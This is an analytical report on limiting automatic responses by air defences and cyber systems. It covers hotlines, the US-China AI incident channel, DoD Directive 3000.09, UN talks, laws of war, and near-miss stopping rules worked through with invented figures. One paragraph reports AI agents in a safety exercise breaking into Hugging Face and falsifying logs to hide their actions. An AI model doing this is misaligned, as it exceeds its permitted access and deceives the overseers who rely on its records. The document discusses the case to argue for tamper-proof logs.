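A defensive-only rule lets a system destroy an incoming object automatically but never attack the place it came from. In the example, the North could shoot down missiles without approval, but only senior commanders could order a strike on southern territory. The rule also prohibits automatic counter-attacks on computer networks. It works well against missiles and small drones, but offers much less protection when the incoming object could be a crewed aircraft, because the weapon that shot down flight 752 was also defensive.

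Geographic limits can prevent some of the most provocative mistakes. A battery near a border could fire automatically only at objects that are over its own country's territory and heading for something it protects. These limits leave less time to respond. If automatic fire is allowed only within 10 kilometres, a missile flying at the speed of sound reaches the battery 29 seconds after crossing that limit. With a 40-kilometre limit, it takes nearly two minutes. A designer could set a longer limit for objects that have clearly come from a launcher and a shorter one for objects of unknown origin.

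A pause before retaliation does little harm if the state can still retaliate afterwards. Meanwhile, the defence can keep destroying incoming missiles while people check whether the first engagement was a mistake. An opponent who knows about the pause might use it to attack again, so the length of the pause should depend on how well the state's remaining forces could survive another attack. The results with deadlines in Payne's games are a reason to be wary of ultimatums, though they come from language models. Requiring approval before retaliation is safer than retaliating automatically when the time runs out.

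### Admitting the mistake

A hotline can stop a chain of retaliation only if the message arrives before the other side responds. If two automated forces exchange fire every 30 seconds and it takes ten minutes to reach someone with authority, 20 responses could occur in that time. Hotlines therefore work best when combined with a pause in automatic fire.

The other side must also have a reason to believe the message, because a state that attacked deliberately might claim an accident too. Actions that would spoil a real attack are much more convincing than an apology. Suppose southern leaders think there is an even chance that the shootdown was a mistake. If 90% of mistaken governments and 60% of deliberate attackers would claim an accident, the claim raises the probability of a mistake only to 60%. Suppose the North also switches off nearby batteries and shares the radar recording. If 80%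 of mistaken governments but only 5% of attackers would do all three, the probability rises to 94%.

A government may prefer to stay silent because it fears blame or hopes the opponent will be intimidated. Iran denied shooting down flight 752 for three days. A delay that long could be disastrous if the victim's forces were preparing to retaliate. Officials often won't know the cause in the first few minutes, but they can still say that they did not order an attack, that they have stopped automatic fire in the area, and when they will call again. Preparing this message in advance would save time and reduce the risk of giving a false assurance.

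### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Before the summit, they had discussed a notification system that might include warnings when one country's autonomous system did something the other could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. The stated worry was that one automated system could respond to a provocation and trigger another.

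Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them to establish a "bilateral communication channel" but do not explain how it will work. The American statement uses "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments also created a separate dialogue about risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November.

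The channel was still being set up in November. In a speech quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own advanced models. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a Straits Times article written before a meeting between the two presidents that month, quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who said the real questions were how the text defines an incident and who is at each end of the channel.

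In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, said that the US and Chinese governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

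A company's report may be hard to rely on because AI agents can falsify logs. In a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. If agents did the same to a Chinese power company, American officials might honestly deny an attack without being able to show what had happened. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. Logs that the agents cannot alter would make that assurance much easier to give.

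The channel may also fail to cover many mistakes by automated defences. Bessent described incidents involving advanced AI models, but a missile battery that follows fixed rules can shoot down an aircraft without such a model. For military use, an incident would be better defined by its effect, such as unauthorised fire or damage across a border, so that nobody has to establish what kind of software was responsible before using the channel.

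Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Regular test calls would be an easy way to begin. They would show how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an automatic response, whether each side can confirm the caller's identity, and what happens when a call comes in the middle of the night.

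## Granting and withdrawing permission to respond automatically

Permission to respond automatically should cover a particular response, place and time, much as SecODD limits security software, and should expire on a set date. A system that can safely jam drones over its own base at night may be too unreliable to fire at aircraft at noon, so an authority that approves "automatic mode" as a whole accepts very different risks at once.

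The authority should ask the applicant for:

- the traffic in each zone at each hour, and the expected number of mistaken responses a year
- the estimated harm of a mistaken response and of a missed attack, with a low and a high guess for each
- the faults that would disable several checks at once
- the time an operator would have to approve or stop the response
- the name of the person who can switch it off, and how long that takes

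### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement by deciding where and when to switch on an automatic mode, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

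The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. Supervised defences against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from that review but must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, a legal review, trained operators and controls that those operators can readily understand. Commanders need specific approval to modify these defences for uses outside the exemption.

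The exemption also assumes that a supervisor can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard to guarantee for a gun that fires six seconds after detection.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the department's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and requires tests rigorous enough for the harm an unintended engagement could cause. An approving authority therefore has to choose a maximum error rate and justify it.

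The 2023 text may not remain in force for long. In June the White House ordered an update by 3 September, with annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since.

Other documents suggest that the Pentagon wants to give machines more authority. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" removed the human judgement requirement, although the text of the 2023 directive still includes it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical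 operational decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, which has fired without human input for decades, unless the official meant only newer AI systems.

Congress may turn some of these policies into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons on 10 June. The bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

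### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, that they may grant temporary approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and that legal reviews should take no more than ten days. The memo does not change the rules on when crews may use the weapons. Vincent reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

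Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because a base waiting a year for a jammer lacks that protection in the meantime. But if only refusals need a signed explanation, a busy official has a reason to approve requests to avoid writing one. Approvals should also need a signed explanation that states the expected number of mistakes.

The memo also tells the services to accept each other's test results and not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time on checks such as whether a laser's shut-off works, but relying on false-alarm results from another site is dangerous because the same weapon can have a precision of 87% at a remote outpost and 6% beside an airport. A change of site should therefore count as a material change.

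### Where the UN talks stand

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. On 21 November, a review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The experts will make recommendations on its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

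CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on firm rules. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of the three could block it. ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Other states see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on people and states, not machines.

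The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It called for such rules again as the conference ended (ICRC, 2026). A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument is more than the talks had produced in over a decade, but it does not yet set any rules for weapon designers to follow.

The experts' July draft, one example of such rules, would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports these elements and proposes two more: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. This limit would allow most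 missile defences but do little to prevent their worst mistakes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was firing at a missile, which the limit would permit.

### Honest mistakes under the laws of war

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

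An honest mistake does not necessarily break this rule. Courts judge a decision by the information the person had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Lothar Rendulic, a German general, of devastating northern Norway without military need. Rendulic had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were in close pursuit, and the tribunal accepted that the situation had looked that way.

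Criminal liability usually requires more than a mistake. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it negates that intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter view in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness could be enough. A commander who leaves an automatic mode on after repeated warnings about its errors would be harder to convict under the Court's standard than under the tribunal's.

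When a system responds automatically, nobody decides on the particular target, so the people who choose the settings and switch the system on are mainly responsible for taking precautions, and they have to do so in advance. A receiver for airliners' position broadcasts is simple and cheap, and an authority that did not install one at a base beside an airport would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible.

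A state may pay compensation even if no one has committed a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The duty to verify targets protects civilians, so a mistaken attack on a state's own aircraft falls mostly under national military law.

### An approval for a base near an airport

Suppose a base lies close to an airport that handles 500 flights a day and closes from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its commander wants the air defence system to jam drones and shoot at drones and missiles automatically. The figures in this example are invented. The system has already run at the site with its responses disabled. It took 300,000 error-free flights, or about 20 months, to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000 for airliners alone.

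| Harmless traffic within 5 km | Tracks a year | Share misjudged as threats | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 182,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 |
| Light aircraft and helicopters | 7,300 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 |
| Private and commercial drones | 3,650 | 1 in 20 | 182.5 |
| Birds and balloons | 73,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 73 |

The system raises about 265 false alarms a year in total. The authority expects 12 hostile drones a year, half of them at night, and the system detects 90% of all hostile drones. An alarm at 5 kilometres therefore has about a 4% chance of being real.

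Most harmless objects never come within 2 kilometres of the base, so an alarm there is better evidence of a threat. In that inner zone the system raises 26 false alarms a year while the airport is open and 3.6 while it is closed at night, with 5.4 true alarms in each period. Precision is therefore 17% in opening hours and 60% at night.

If jamming a harmless drone costs $2,000 and jamming a hostile one prevents $20,000 of damage, jamming is justified when the probability that the drone is hostile is above about 9%. While the airport is open, a jammer might disturb airliners' navigation. Suppose each use has a one in ten chance of causing a closure that costs $500,000. That adds an expected $50,000 to the cost of a mistake and raises the threshold to about 72%.

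| Response | Conditions | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, alert an operator and point a camera | Always, within 5 km | Automatic | Each mistake costs a minute or two of attention |
| Jam a drone | Inner zone, airport closed, no crewed aircraft within 10 km | Automatic, for up to a minute | 60% of alarms are real and the threshold is 9% |
| Jam a drone | Inner zone, airport open | Refused: an operator must call the control tower first | 17% of alarms are real and the threshold is 72% |
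| Jam a drone | Outside the inner zone | Refused | Only 4% of alarms are real, and the drone could fall on houses |
| Shoot at a drone | Always | Refused: an operator must approve | There is time to ask |
| Shoot at a missile | Airspace open | Refused: an operator must approve | The system would sometimes hit an airliner |
| Shoot at a missile | Confirmed attack, and the tower reports that the airspace is empty | Automatic, for two hours at a time | There is little else to hit and no time to ask |

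A drone flying at 40 metres a second takes about two minutes to cover 5 kilometres, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check it. Automatic fire would therefore gain little against a single drone, and it could kill the crew of a medical helicopter mistaken for one. The operator would run out of time if more than four drones came at once, so the commander would need to apply separately for permission to fire automatically on a swarm.

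The refusal to let the system shoot at missiles in open airspace without approval is the hardest to accept, because a surprise missile might arrive before anyone could approve a shot. But the system mistakes an average of 1.8 airliners a year for missiles. Even if context checks cleared eight in nine of them, it would fire at an airliner about once every five years. With 176 people aboard each airliner, that would kill an average of 36 people a year, more than if a surprise missile killed 20 people at the base every year.

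The refusals give each daytime intruder extra time over the base while someone calls the tower, and some will finish filming or drop something before the jammer starts. The authority should record that it accepted this risk, so that a later commander does not mistake it for an oversight.

### Counting near misses

The approval relies on estimates that can become outdated as traffic, software and enemies change. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in the system's surroundings, the data and how people use the system. It also requires new tests after software changes to confirm that the safety features still work.

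Practice may lag behind policy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and surveillance tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this.

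The system at the base should automatically record every alarm, including those that nobody acted on. Each record needs the sensor data, the score, the result of every context check, the software version, any known faults, and what the object turned out to be. A log of only engagements would omit nearly all the evidence about false alarms. It would also hide missed attacks, which investigators can find only by comparing the records with data from other radars and with damage on the ground.

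A near miss is a false alarm that would have caused serious harm if the last safeguard had failed. At the invented base, the system misjudges about nine crewed aircraft a year. Context checks should clear eight of them, leaving about one for an operator to stop. If operators wrongly approve one such case in 20, the base will shoot at a crewed aircraft about once in 20 years. Counting near misses therefore reveals deterioration much sooner than counting shootdowns.

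Crews have to be able to report near misses without being punished for them. A long period without reports is also worth investigating, because the logging may have failed or people may have stopped reporting. If near misses happen once a year on average, the chance of having none in three years is only 5%.

### A stopping rule

The authority should decide in advance how many near misses will end the permission, because after each one there will be a plausible reason to carry on. If near misses occur independently at an average of λ a year, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

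P(k near misses) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If a system produces false alarms at the promised rate of one a year, the chance of three or fewer in a year is e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 98%, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. A system that produces four in a year has either been very unlucky or has a higher false alarm rate than its designers promised.

| Near misses in a year that trigger a stop | Chance of stopping if the rate is 1 a year, as promised | Chance of stopping if the rate is really 3 a year |
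|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 80% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 18% |

A limit of four rarely stops a good system, but almost two times in three it would let a system three times worse than promised run for the whole year. The authority can lower the limit where the fallback is nearly as good as automatic response. At the base, an operator can take over the jamming with only a short delay, so a limit of three would be reasonable. On a ship under missile attack, a needless stop could lead to deaths, so a limit of four makes more sense.

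Some patterns justify suspending the permission sooner. If near misses occur independently at an average rate of one a year, the chance that two will fall within seven days of each other during a year is only about 2%. Two in one week should therefore also suspend the permission, since they may share a cause, such as a bad software update, that is still present. A single near miss is enough if it reveals a fault that could recur immediately, such as a misaligned radar.

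Network defenders can detect a rise in mistakes much faster because their mistakes are more frequent. If a company averages two mistaken isolations a day, or 60 in a 30-day month, it has about a 2% chance of seeing 77 or more in a month. If the rate rose by half, it would see at least 77 in more than nine months out of ten.

The rule also has to specify what happens after a stop. The system returns to human approval, and someone other than its operators investigates. Permission resumes only after engineers have reproduced the fault, repaired it and tested the repair. If nobody can find a cause, the authority should repeat the approval process assuming the higher error rate, instead of waiting for a month without false alarms.

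### What the Patriot and Aegis corrections cost

After the Tornado shootdown in March 2003, commanders stopped Patriot from launching automatically by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby. They acted within days, without waiting for an inquiry, which was the right response to a fatal mistake with an unknown cause. Crews then needed time to bring a launcher back to "ready" before each shot. No official figure for that delay seems to be public, but a ten-second delay would let a missile at three times the speed of sound travel another 10 kilometres. The batteries nevertheless engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended during the campaign.

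However, the order left the computers in automatic mode, and the F/A-18 shootdown followed. An authority that withdraws permission should take the computers out of automatic mode. It should then make the launchers safe, feed the system a simulated hostile track, and check that the system does not command a launch.

The US Navy's correction after December 2024 was slower and more thorough. The Navy has spent at least $55 million on Aegis, roughly the price of the lost Super Hornet, but the time taken from its ships and crews is probably the greater burden. A ship cannot defend a carrier while it is installing and testing new software, and its crew has to learn what has changed. The Navy does not appear to have published how many days its ships lost.

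A stopping rule for IFF faults would have been a less disruptive correction before the shots. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and the rule could have required stronger evidence for every engagement until technicians repaired it. This would also have reduced readiness somewhat, because the Houthis were attacking and a crew that demanded more evidence might have fired too late at a real missile. But every shift would have known about the fault.

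The Defense Science Board could not explain why nobody had repaired Mode 4 IFF after it failed in training exercises. Divided responsibility is a likely reason. An Army battery's interrogator has to work with another service's transponder, so each service could regard the fault as partly the other's, and one might have to pay for a repair that protected the other's aircrew. Failed replies in exercises also kill nobody, so the repair is easy to postpone.

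Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires every obstacle to an approval to have an owner, a deadline and a way to escalate it to a more senior official. An authority could impose the same terms on every known fault in an automated defence, and let the permission to respond automatically lapse if the fault is not repaired by the deadline.
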